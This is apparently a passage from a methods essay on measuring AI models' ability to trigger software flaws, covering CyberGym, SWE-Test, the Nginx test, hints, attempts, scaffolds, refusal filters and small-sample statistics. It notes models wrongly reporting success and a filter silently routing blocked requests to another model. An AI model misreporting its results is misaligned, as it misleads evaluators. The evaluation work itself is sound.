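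Adding the baseline would take at most 4,032 core-hours, less than half of the 8,906 that the review used. This allows three six-hour runs on 16 cores (288 core-hours) for each of the 14 flaws, with the other 13 patched as in the main test. Patching matters for the baseline too, because an easy flaw can keep stopping the fuzzer before it reaches deeper ones, as happened in one Java project from the final.

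The review's design suits Nginx particularly well because the review's fuzzer was told which harness to use, as is a model in HonestCyberEval. This arrangement was less fair to the competitors, who had to divide their effort among all the harnesses. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the failure of two of the systems. A longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more than 30 of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an approximation for one setup, not a limit on what fuzzing can do.

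### Turning old flaws into test items

Using historical vulnerabilities avoids the question of whether planted flaws resemble natural ones, and there are thousands to choose from. Most existing security tests still had 200 items or fewer when Wang and colleagues built CyberGym, largely because people prepared the items by hand. Wang and colleagues automated most of that work and collected 1,507 items from 188 projects.

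Wang and colleagues started from the triggering inputs that OSS-Fuzz stores. OSS-Fuzz checks for fixes daily, so it records the day a fault disappeared but not the commit that fixed it. To find the commit, they did a binary search through that day's versions, running the stored input on each version they tried to see whether the fault was still there.

Wang and colleagues then built two versions of the program with sanitizers, one from just before that commit and one from just after. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the programmers' commit message into the description that the model receives. Of the items, 1,368 come from ARVO, an existing collection of OSS-Fuzz flaws in a form that is easy to run. The other 139 are newer flaws that they gathered themselves.

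The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to remove vulnerabilities whose commit message said too little about the problem or described more than one fix. In a human check of 300 cases, this filter had a precision of 96%. They also reran each stored input to confirm that it still worked, and removed items that looked like duplicates. The later audit by Ding and Wu still found an inconsistency in more than a fifth of the items, so a high score for one filter does not guarantee that the finished set is clean.

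Filters also change which flaws the test contains. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports how many candidates each step removed in preparing a related test, in which models must also write a patch. Filtering by commit message removed about half and left about 1,400. About 1,200 remained after the researchers rebuilt the programs and reran the inputs. Only about 800 of those had tests that an AI agent could find and run, and experts then rejected about a quarter, which left 615. The pipeline has since produced more, for a total of 920.

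So roughly four out of five candidates dropped out before the first version was ready. Those that remain come disproportionately from projects whose programmers write clear commit messages and good tests, and whose old versions still compile. Nobody knows whether flaws in such projects are easier or harder to trigger than flaws in other projects. Clear code might help a model, but careful programmers may leave only subtle mistakes.

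CyberGym is also limited to flaws that a fuzzer once triggered. A fuzzer given enough time could therefore solve the whole test, although many items might each take months. The test leaves out flaws that fuzzing can't reach, which are the ones where a model would be most valuable.

Lee and colleagues make a related objection in SEC-bench Pro. A fuzzing harness is a narrow entry point that accepts a string of bytes. They argue that a model can succeed by altering those bytes, without examining the codebase or working out how an outsider would reach the flaw. This seems a little too harsh, since models often have to read a lot of code to write a valid file. But the harness does fix where the input enters, which someone investigating a whole program has to work out.

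For their test, Lee and colleagues took flaws from the bug trackers of two browser engines and from public collections of Linux kernel flaws. A model attacks the engines with ordinary JavaScript and the kernel with a C program, through the same routes as a real attacker. The flaws are also serious. The set from Chrome's V8 engine includes reports that earned their finders more than $1.5 million in rewards. The researchers collected 450 V8 reports, but only 103 passed all their checks. This realism limits variety, since all 344 items come from three programs, while CyberGym covers 188 programs.

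### Asking for a branch instead of a flaw

In each of SWE-Test's 60 tasks, the model must make a program take a particular branch. Shi and colleagues avoid published flaws because they argue that models can memorize them. They also avoid planted flaws, which are simple to grade but which they think seldom lie as deep in the code as real ones or require such specific inputs.

The researchers find the branches by fuzzing. They run a fuzzer on a real program and record which branches its inputs take. When an input takes a branch that no earlier input had taken, they save the location, the chain of function calls that led there, and the input. The model later receives the source code and the location, but not the saved input.

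Each target is a line in one particular build of a program, so a model can't have read a bug report or patch for it. The method also scales well, since a fuzzer will supply new branches for as long as it runs. The 60 tasks cover 16 programs, including the PHP language and libraries for fonts, XML and encryption.

Triggering a flaw is similar to taking a branch, because in both cases the model has to work backward from a condition to an input that meets it. AddressSanitizer detects memory errors by adding a branch before each memory access, which the program takes if the access is illegal.

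However, in SWE-Test the condition is written in the code. The label shop's harness checks whether the first word is "gift", so a model that has to take that branch can see exactly what it needs. But no line in `make_label` compares the length of a name with ten. The programmer forgot that check, so a model can discover the condition only by noticing that the block has ten bytes and that the loop never counts them. SWE-Test's fixed tasks don't require that step. And as the Magma experiment showed, an input can reach the right code without triggering the flaw.

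There is some evidence that the two abilities go together. In the open-ended part of SWE-Test, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview covered the most new code and found the most confirmed bugs (seven), while Qwen3.7-Max covered the least and found none. The other three models ranked in almost the same order on both measures. But this comparison includes only five models and 13 distinct bugs, and a model that is better at programming in general would probably do better on both. Shi and colleagues call the branch tasks a proxy. A good result is best read as evidence that a model can steer a program to a chosen place, which is a large part of triggering a flaw.

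As with CyberGym, a fuzzer has already solved all the fixed tasks. The open-ended part avoids this by giving each model the inputs a fuzzer collected in 72 hours as a starting point. By then the fuzzer has usually taken the easy branches, and the model gets credit only for going further. Testers could similarly build a set of flaws by fuzzing their candidates for three days and keeping only those the fuzzer fails to trigger.

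### What a fair set needs

No single source of vulnerabilities suits every purpose, so it makes sense to combine them. Newly planted flaws show how a model does on flaws it can't have memorized, and historical ones show how it handles mistakes that programmers really make. If a model does much better on the historical flaws, even though they are harder for fuzzers, the cause may be contamination. If it does much better on the planted ones, they may be too easy.

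Beyond that, a fair set should have the following properties.

- **The planted flaws fit the program.** Testers could mix them with historical flaws and ask the project's developers to pick out the planted ones. If the developers can do this easily, a model may be able to as well.
- **The testers publish a fuzzing baseline for every item.** It should include the number of cores, the time limit and the inputs the fuzzer started from, so that readers can see which successes required more than a fuzzer.
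- **The items vary in what makes them hard.** Some flaws should be hard to notice and others hard to trigger. If the prompt already points to the flawed file, as in the Nginx test, the second kind is much more useful.
- **No project or type of flaw dominates.** Otherwise a model that happens to know Wireshark, or is good at overflows, gets a score that says little about the rest.
- **The testers report what they left out.** Readers need to know how many candidates each filter removed, and why.
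- **Some items contain no planted flaw, if the test includes searching.** These should look like the others in length and style, or a model can guess which ones to skip.

A set with all of these properties would be expensive. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* ranks CyberGym above HonestCyberEval for rigor, mainly because CyberGym has many more flaws of more kinds, but also rates it the most expensive of the three tests compared. Testers with little money could run a small set first and save the large one for models that do well on the small one. The small set then has to be easy enough that a capable model won't fail it by accident, so it should, after all, include some flaws that a fuzzer can find.

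## How much do hints, attempts and tools change the score?

Two teams can test the same model on the same flaws and get very different scores. One team might name the faulty file, allow 15 attempts and let the model run scripts, while the other supplies only the codebase and accepts a single answer. These choices can affect the score as much as the choice of model does.

### Four levels of hints

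In the Nginx test, the prompt contains the faulty files and the name of the expected fault, so the model has very little to search for. Ristea and Mavroudis report no runs without these hints, so nobody knows how much the hints raise the scores.

Wang and colleagues did measure the effect for CyberGym. They defined four levels of information, each adding to the one below. The table shows what each level would add in the label shop and the results they got with GPT-4.1.

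| Level | What the model gets | In the label shop | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The codebase | The shop's source code | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw | "`make_label` does not check the length of the name" | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the crash report from the original triggering input | The name of the fault, the function and the line | About 13% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched codebase | The new length check | About 17% |

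The description nearly tripled GPT-4.1's score, but part of that gain probably comes from the grading. Without a description, the model has no information about which flaw counts. The prompt also includes an instruction to stop as soon as the program crashes, so a model that triggers a different flaw first will stop and get no credit.

Even with the patch, GPT-4.1 failed on more than four out of five items. The patch showed what was wrong and where, so most of the remaining difficulty was probably in writing an input that reached the vulnerable code. In about a quarter of these runs, the model also gave up early or wrongly reported success.

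GPT-4.1 searched somewhat less when it had hints. It ran file-search commands about 30 times per item with only the description, and 22 times with the crash report. With the patch as well, the number rose to 27, perhaps because the model then had two codebases to look through.

The Nginx test doesn't match any of these levels, because its prompt includes the right files but no description of the flaw. The same version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet triggered 71% of the flaws in the Nginx test and about 12% at level 1 of CyberGym. The hints are probably one reason for the gap, though the flaws, attempts and reasoning settings also differed.

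Hints may affect current models differently. GLM-5.3 passes about 85% of the items at level 1, so more hints could add at most about 15 points, and taking hints away would be more informative. depthfirst considers level 1 saturated, meaning that scores have bunched up near the top. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that nearly saturated tests hid how much better Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. A test with several hint levels lets testers remove the description and keep using the same flaws.

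### Showing a model only the vulnerable function

Claude Mythos Preview also led to a public argument about hints. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found many old flaws, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in another operating system, OpenBSD. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving much smaller and cheaper models the function that contained the flaw, with some context, and asking for a security assessment. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, a buffer overflow, but only one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw.

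Fort founded AISLE, a security company that uses models from several developers. The FreeBSD result suited his argument that the system around a model matters more than the model.

A reader noticed that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the patched FreeBSD function. Fort then showed the models each version three times. The six models with complete results found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original function, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the patched one. A commenter on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw".

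Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) is the most useful reply because it varies the hint and keeps the flaw the same. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, ran each of five models eight times on the whole source file and eight times on the vulnerable function alone. With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 reported the right flaw as its main finding and explained part of the mechanism in two of eight runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus never did. With only the function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all eight runs and Qwen 3.6 Plus in six.

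The Nginx prompt contains whole files, so in this respect it is closer to Semgrep's harder condition than to Fort's experiment. But it specifies the expected fault, which Semgrep's prompt did not.

Fort agrees that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a full scan, but he argues that a well-designed system would narrow down the code by itself. AISLE's *System Over Model* later reported that a simple system could find real flaws in an entire codebase without directions. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar repeated the FreeBSD search on about 50 files with two freely available models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but the correct report was hard to pick out from the false alarms.

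In the Nginx test, a false alarm only uses up an attempt, so the test can't show whether a model would raise an alarm about safe code.

### How attempts add up

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of triggering a flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of failing eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the model has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. With 15 attempts, the chance rises to 79%. In general, if the chance per attempt is p and the model gets k attempts, the chance of at least one success is

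1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table also includes 25 attempts, the maximum under the default settings of the HonestCyberEval code.

| Chance per attempt | 8 attempts | 15 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 14% | 22% |
| 10% | 57% | 79% | 93% |
| 30% | 94% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

Going from 8 to 15 attempts makes little difference for flaws that a model finds easy or nearly impossible. For flaws in between, it can add more than 20 percentage points.

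Attempts in the Nginx test aren't independent, because the model sees the output of one attempt before it writes the next. In the label shop, a model that tries "gift Gwendolyn" and gets a normal label back may try a longer name, so its second attempt is much more likely to work than its first. But a model that wrongly suspects `make_address` may use all five attempts in a round on long addresses, which gives it little more chance of success than a single attempt.

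The formula also fails if some flaws are much harder than others. Suppose a model triggers 10% of the flaws in a test on its first attempt. If it has a 10% chance on every flaw, 15 independent attempts would bring its score to about 79%. If it is certain to trigger one flaw in ten and unable to trigger the rest, its score would stay at 10% however often it tried. The first attempts alone can't show which is true.

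The December 2024 results for o1-preview fall somewhere in between. Nine of the model's 23 first and second attempts succeeded, but only two of its 23 attempts from the third to the eighth did. By then the model had already triggered the easy flaws, and the feedback didn't make up for the difficulty of the rest.

Ristea and Mavroudis limited each round to five attempts after finding in initial tests that further attempts brought no improvement. This is a sensible way to save money, but the right limit depends on the model. A later model that uses feedback better might still be improving on its sixth attempt.

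Other tests count attempts differently. In CyberGym, one run can take up to 100 steps, each of which can be anything from listing files to testing an input. Most of Claude Sonnet 4's successes came between steps 20 and 80, and nearly half of its runs ended close to the limit without success. The CyberGym leaderboard also accepts entries with several runs per item and counts an item as solved if any run succeeds. It lists the number of runs for each entry, so readers can check this before comparing scores.

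### The same 14 flaws, tested twice

Ristea and his colleagues tested six models in both versions of their paper, so the Nginx test shows how much scores can change when the models and flaws stay the same.

| Model | Triggered, December 2024 | Triggered, August 2025 | Estimate for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 11 | 13 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3 | 6 | 5.1 |
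| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 4 | 5.1 |
| o1-mini | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 35.5 |

o1-preview's score rose by 14 points. The published percentages differ by 28 points because the 2024 figure of 64.71% came from dividing by 17 instead of 14.

The ranking changed too. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with o1-mini for last place in 2024 but came second among these six models in 2025.

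Between the two versions, the limit rose from eight attempts in one round to 15 attempts in three rounds. Ristea and Mavroudis also moved the test to Inspect and had most models submit their inputs through *tool calls*, structured messages that software can read directly. This avoided the earlier problem of extracting inputs from replies in many different formats. Some of the failures in 2024 may therefore have been good inputs that the software misread.

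The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the effect of the extra attempts alone. It assumes attempts are independent and a model has the same chance on every flaw. Under these assumptions, a model that triggers two of 14 flaws with eight attempts per flaw has about a 1.9% chance of success on each attempt, and would trigger about 3.5 flaws with 15 attempts per flaw.

The estimated total is very close to the real one, but this doesn't show that the extra attempts explain the whole gain. The estimate is probably too high, because the flaws that remain after eight attempts tend to be the hard ones, as o1-preview's results show. It also fits some models badly. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet triggered five more flaws, but the estimate for it was only one or two.

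o1-mini's score may have dropped because each round in 2025 ended after the fifth attempt. One of its two successes in 2024 came on the eighth. The scores differ by only one flaw, so the drop could also be due to chance.

Nobody can separate these causes, because the researchers changed the limit, the rounds and the software together. They could have separated them by also running the new software with the old limit of eight attempts. It would also help if they published which attempt produced each success. Readers could then remove the effect of the higher limit by comparing the first five attempts in both versions.

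### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason in writing before they act. On a random subset of 300 CyberGym items, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 triggered 7.7% of the flaws with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, so testing it only at the minimal setting would have greatly underestimated the model.

Reasoning brought only modest gains for the three other models tested. However, the two Claude models among them could use at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning, and might have gained more with a higher limit. In the Nginx test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 4,096 reasoning tokens, while o1 and o3-mini ran at high reasoning effort. Token limits and effort levels have no common scale, so testers can't easily give models from different developers the same amount of reasoning.

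Effort can also change a ranking. Shi and colleagues ran seven models on SWE-Test, where a model has to make a program take a particular branch. All seven used the same scaffold and their default settings. GLM-5.1 came last with 23.3%. At high effort it scored 38.3%, which would have put it third against the other models' default scores.

### Feedback after a failed attempt

Shi and colleagues also ran the same 60 tasks with and without feedback. With feedback, the model can run a checker that returns a progress score, showing how close an input is to the target, before settling on one. The average success rate across the seven models was 19.3% without feedback and 36.4% with it.

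With the checker's feedback, the share of runs that reached the right function rose from 62.6% to 75.2%. Among those runs, the share that also took the target branch rose from 30.8% to 48.4%. Without the checker, some models stopped after a near miss because they had no signal that the attempt had failed.

Feedback helped some models much more than others. Qwen3.8-Max solved 30 tasks without feedback and 33 with it, while GLM-5.1 went from one task to 14. The gap between these two models was therefore 29 tasks without feedback and 19 with it.

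Feedback in a sanitizer-based test is usually less helpful than in SWE-Test. If a model submits "gift Gwendolyn", the label shop prints a label, which indicates that the input reached the function but not that the name was one letter too short. Feedback in the Nginx test may therefore add less than the 17 points it added in SWE-Test.

### The software around the model

The choice of scaffold had an even larger effect in SWE-Test. The table gives success rates with feedback for the models that Shi and colleagues ran in more than one scaffold. Claude Code is made by Anthropic, and Terminus 2 is a general scaffold that isn't tied to any of these models' developers.

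| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Scaffold from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | Not tested |

Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max did better in Claude Code than in their own developers' scaffolds. Some of the lower scores are based on fewer than 60 valid results, but the differences are too large for small samples to explain.

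Kimi-K2.6 did badly in Terminus 2 even though it typically made about 240 tool calls per task there, compared with 68 in its developer's scaffold, and ran the checker about six times as often. Each action achieved less, and Shi and colleagues don't identify the reason.

On CyberGym, the choice of scaffold mattered much less. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds with a budget of about $2 per item, and each solved between roughly 7% and 9% of the items. But the scaffolds often solved different items, and together they solved 18.4%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the scaffolds have complementary strengths, but they don't report what happens when one scaffold runs four times, so some of the gain may come from having four attempts instead of one.

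A scaffold can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to security. OpenAI's o4-mini triggered only about 2.5% of the CyberGym flaws, partly because it often stopped to ask for confirmation. No user was there to answer, so those runs ended. A scaffold that automatically replied "continue" would probably have raised its score.

A missing tool can have a similar effect. Triggering the Nginx flaw that Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed takes a request of more than 2,000 characters, and the model's requests were too short. It couldn't run a script, so it had to write out every character itself. The prompt may have made this worse by telling the model to keep its input "not too long". But a model may not use scripts even when it can. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 could have produced long inputs with a line of Python, but in almost a fifth of cases it wrote them out in full and often ran into its output limit.

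Developers can raise their own models' scores by improving the scaffold. In April 2026, Anthropic revised its CyberGym score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 66.6 to 73.8 after changing the scaffold's settings "to better elicit cyber capability". depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports that the company nearly doubled a CyberGym score by redesigning the system around the model. Both companies benefit from high scores, but these are real gains in what the model and its scaffold can do together.

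A rerun that tries to match the original conditions may still give a different score. In Inspect's rerun of the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 11.6%, compared with 9.4% in the original, a difference of about 34 items. The Inspect team had set a limit of 202 messages to match the paper's 100 steps. Their version had no internet access, which should have made the task slightly harder, but it came with some security tools already installed. The published results don't show which of these differences mattered.

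Testers can use one scaffold for every model, as Vals AI does, or set up each model as well as they can. A single scaffold makes the conditions equal, but it may suit some models much better than others. Individual setups give a better idea of what each model can do, but they favor the models on which the testers spent the most time. Ristea and Mavroudis compromised by keeping the prompt and the number of attempts the same while adjusting the reasoning settings and the answer format to each model.

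### When the model refuses

A model may also score badly because it refuses the task. In the 2025 Nginx runs, o1-preview sometimes refused to help with a flaw and then triggered it in a later attempt. With only one attempt per flaw, those refusals would have counted as failures. Allowing more attempts therefore makes scores less sensitive to occasional refusals.

Refusals distort the score even when they are consistent. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic put filters in front of that model in 2026 to screen requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions. A sanitizer-based test run with these filters in place would have given a score close to zero, whatever the model's ability.

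The filters could also cause the opposite mistake. When they blocked a request to Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered it, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. A tester who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

The score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 93% when an older model answered the blocked questions, and at 56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

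Training can also make a model weaker at security tasks. Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities during training and released the model with a filter. If such a model scores badly, testers need its run records to tell whether it tried and failed or never tried.

To find out what an attacker could do after bypassing the filters, testers need an unfiltered version of the model, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

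### What a report needs to state

Shi and colleagues recommend that rankings disclose the scaffold, the type of feedback and the reasoning effort. For a sanitizer-based test, readers need somewhat more than that:

- the exact version of the model and its reasoning setting
- everything the prompt gives away, including file names, the name of the fault and any description of the flaw
- the maximum number of attempts, and whether the model starts afresh at any point
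- what the model sees after a failed attempt
- the scaffold and its version, the available tools, internet access, and any limits on steps, time or output
- the number of refused or blocked requests, and how they affected the score

Ideally, testers would also publish how many flaws the model had triggered after one attempt, after two, and so on up to the limit. A team that could run only five attempts per flaw could then compare its result with the count after five attempts in a longer test, if the other conditions were the same.

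## What can 14 vulnerabilities in one program show?

Even if testers keep all these conditions the same for every model and report them in full, a score on the Nginx test still depends partly on luck. o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws, but its word choices are partly random, so it might have triggered 12 or 14 in another run. If the competition's organizers had planted 14 different flaws, it might have triggered 10.

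### How precise is 13 out of 14?

A model's *true success rate* is the share of flaws it would trigger in a very large supply of flaws like the 14 in the test. The test score is an estimate of that rate, and a *95% confidence interval* is a range around the estimate. If testers repeatedly drew new sets of flaws and calculated a range from each set, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true rate.

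The usual calculation starts with the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate. For a score p on n items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed success rate. For 13 of 14, it runs from 79% to 106%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 14 of 14, it has no width, which wrongly implies that 14 successes are enough to prove a model never fails.

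The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests with known true rates. The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

An exact method avoids this problem by asking which true rates would make the score very surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of at least 13 successes in 14 is

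p¹⁴ + 14p¹³(1 − p).

The lower end of the interval is 66.1%, the value of p at which the chance of 13 or more successes is 2.5%. The upper end is 99.8%, where the chance of 13 or fewer successes is 2.5%.

| Model | Flaws triggered | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13 | 66% to 99.8% | 69% to 99% |
| o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 42% to 92% | 45% to 88% |
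| o1 | 9 | 35% to 87% | 39% to 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 | 23% to 77% | 27% to 73% |
| o1-mini | 1 | 0.2% to 34% | 1% to 31% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson method, a 1927 approximation that works well on small samples. The choice makes little difference here, since with either method Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true rate could be below half or close to 90%. Ristea and Mavroudis give o1-preview's score as 92.85%, which is far more precise than a test on 14 flaws can justify.

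### Which flaws does the interval describe?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The competition's organizers picked the Nginx flaws by hand, not at random, so the interval describes, at best, other flaws that the same team might have planted in Nginx for the same purpose. It doesn't cover the mistakes that Nginx's own programmers make, or flaws in other C programs.

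Even for that narrow population, the interval is only a rough guide. If the organizers deliberately mixed easy and hard flaws, another set of 14 would probably have a similar mix, so scores would vary less than the interval implies. If they preferred flaws that make a good contest, their sets could all be harder, or all be easier, than Nginx flaws in general, and the interval wouldn't reflect that.

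Some readers may only want to know how well a model does on these 14 flaws. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call this *benchmark accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call performance on the wider universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The intervals in the table are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the flaws are fixed and only the model's own randomness matters. Testers would have to run the model several times to calculate the right intervals.

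### Is o1-preview better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet?

The overlap between these two models' intervals doesn't settle whether the models differ, because both worked on the same flaws. Miller recommends comparing models item by item. Some flaws are hard for every model, and this comparison removes much of the variation caused by such differences in difficulty.

The simplest such comparison is the *sign test*, which counts only the flaws that one model triggered and the other didn't. If the models are equally good, each of these flaws is like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. If one model triggered all n of these flaws, the p-value is 2 × (½)ⁿ.

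| Flaws only the first model triggered | Flaws only the second model triggered | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |

A lead of fewer than six flaws can therefore never reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

In the published results, o1-preview missed only one of the 14 flaws, a use after free in the web code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed the same flaw and three others. o1-preview therefore triggered three flaws that Claude missed, and Claude triggered none that o1-preview missed. Chance could easily explain this three-to-none split (p = 0.25). o3-mini also triggered ten flaws, so its split against o1-preview must be either three to none or four to one.

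The same reasoning applies to the odd result that o1 did worse than o1-preview. The paper doesn't show which nine of the 14 flaws o1 triggered, but o1-preview missed only one. The flaws that only one of the two models triggered must therefore split four to none or five to one in o1-preview's favor. The p-value is 0.13 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, so the difference may be due to chance.

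Against GPT-4.5, o1-preview wins six to none, which just passes the threshold. But o1-preview is the best of 12 models, and comparing it with the other 11 gives 11 chances to find a lucky result. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.0045. Passing the lower threshold takes a split of at least nine to none, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-mini are that far behind.

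A large p-value doesn't show that two models are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues describe a simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all true success rates as equally likely, then updates on the scores. For scores of 13 and 10 out of 14, it gives a probability of about 92% that the model with 13, o1-preview, has the higher true rate. If someone has to choose between the two for work like this, o1-preview is the better choice, with about one chance in 12 of being wrong.

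### How many flaws would settle it?

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose one model's true rate is 90% and another's is 70%, and each model gets its own separate set of flaws. The number of flaws needed per model is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, and p̄ is their average, 80%. The 1.96 comes from the threshold of 0.05 and the 0.84 from the power of 80%. The answer is about 62 flaws per model.

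Fewer flaws may be enough if both models work on the same ones. In the best case, where the weaker model never triggers a flaw that the stronger one misses, about 39 shared flaws give 80% power. With 14 shared flaws, the sign test would detect this 20-point difference less than one time in ten.

Detecting smaller differences requires far more test items. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. CyberGym is large enough by this standard, but a team planting flaws by hand is unlikely to reach 1,000.

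### When a model triggers nothing

If a model's true rate of triggering such flaws is p, the chance that it triggers none of the 14 is (1 − p)¹⁴, which is 5% when p is 19%. So by the usual 5% standard, a score of zero is compatible with a model that would trigger almost one such flaw in five. This bound is one-sided because the only question is how high the true rate could be.

The bound falls slowly as the test grows. A model has to fail on 59 flaws in a row before testers can put its true success rate below 5%, and on about 300 before they can put it below 1%. The bound is nearly useless for small groups of flaws within the Nginx set. A model that missed all three use-after-free flaws could still have a true success rate as high as 63% on flaws of that kind, so these results can't show which kinds of flaw a model is unable to trigger.

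### Fourteen flaws that have a lot in common

All these calculations assume that the flaws are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't make success on another more likely. That is doubtful for Nginx, because the same team planted all 14 flaws in one program, and 11 of them use the web harness. A model that knows the rules for web requests unusually well has an advantage on all 11, while trouble writing long inputs may cause a model to miss several flaws for that reason alone.

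Pollsters have the same problem when they interview 14 members of one family, because they learn less about the country than they would from 14 strangers. The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures this overlap as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups, which here are programs. If r is 0, results for two flaws in the same program are no more alike than results for flaws in different programs, while an r of 1 means that a model triggers either every flaw in a program or none.

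With m flaws per program, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)r.

If r is 0.2, the design effect for Nginx is 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, so the 14 vulnerabilities provide about as much information as four independent ones (14 / 3.6). Even if a model triggered four out of four independent vulnerabilities, the exact interval for its success rate would be 40% to 100%.

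The 0.2 is only an assumption. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured r on two other tests. It was typically about 0.034 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python projects, and about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of the same school math problem by changing details such as the numbers. The table shows how many independent flaws 14 flaws would count as at each value of r, depending on how testers spread them over programs.

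| Arrangement of 14 flaws | r = 0.034 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in one program | 9.7 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 7 in each of two programs | 11.6 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 in each of seven programs | 13.5 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| 1 in each of 14 programs | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The Nginx flaws differ from each other much more than versions of one math problem do, so an r near 0.74 is unlikely. But r can't be estimated from this test, because that requires comparing the differences between programs with the differences within them, and the test has only one program.

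Standard corrections fail for the same reason. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which use the sum of each group's deviations from the overall average. With only one group, those deviations sum to zero, so the basic formula gives a standard error of zero. Qiu saw a similar failure with a method that resamples whole projects. When 40 SWE-bench tasks all came from one project, none of the method's 95% intervals contained the true score.

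Qiu solves this by estimating r from earlier results on similar items. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. Testers with item-by-item results from CyberGym could estimate r for historical C vulnerabilities and, with some caution, use that estimate for planted ones.

CyberGym has a milder version of the same problem, because ten of its 188 projects supply more than a third of the items. If r were 0.2 here too, its 1,507 items would be equivalent to at most about 260 independent ones. Wang and colleagues resampled the items to make the mix of projects and crash types more balanced, and their conclusions about the models held.

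### More runs or more programs?

Testers with money to spare can run the same flaws again or add flaws in other programs. Both reduce uncertainty, but about different things.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. *Prediction noise* arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and *data noise* arises from the choice of questions. Repeating a test and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise.

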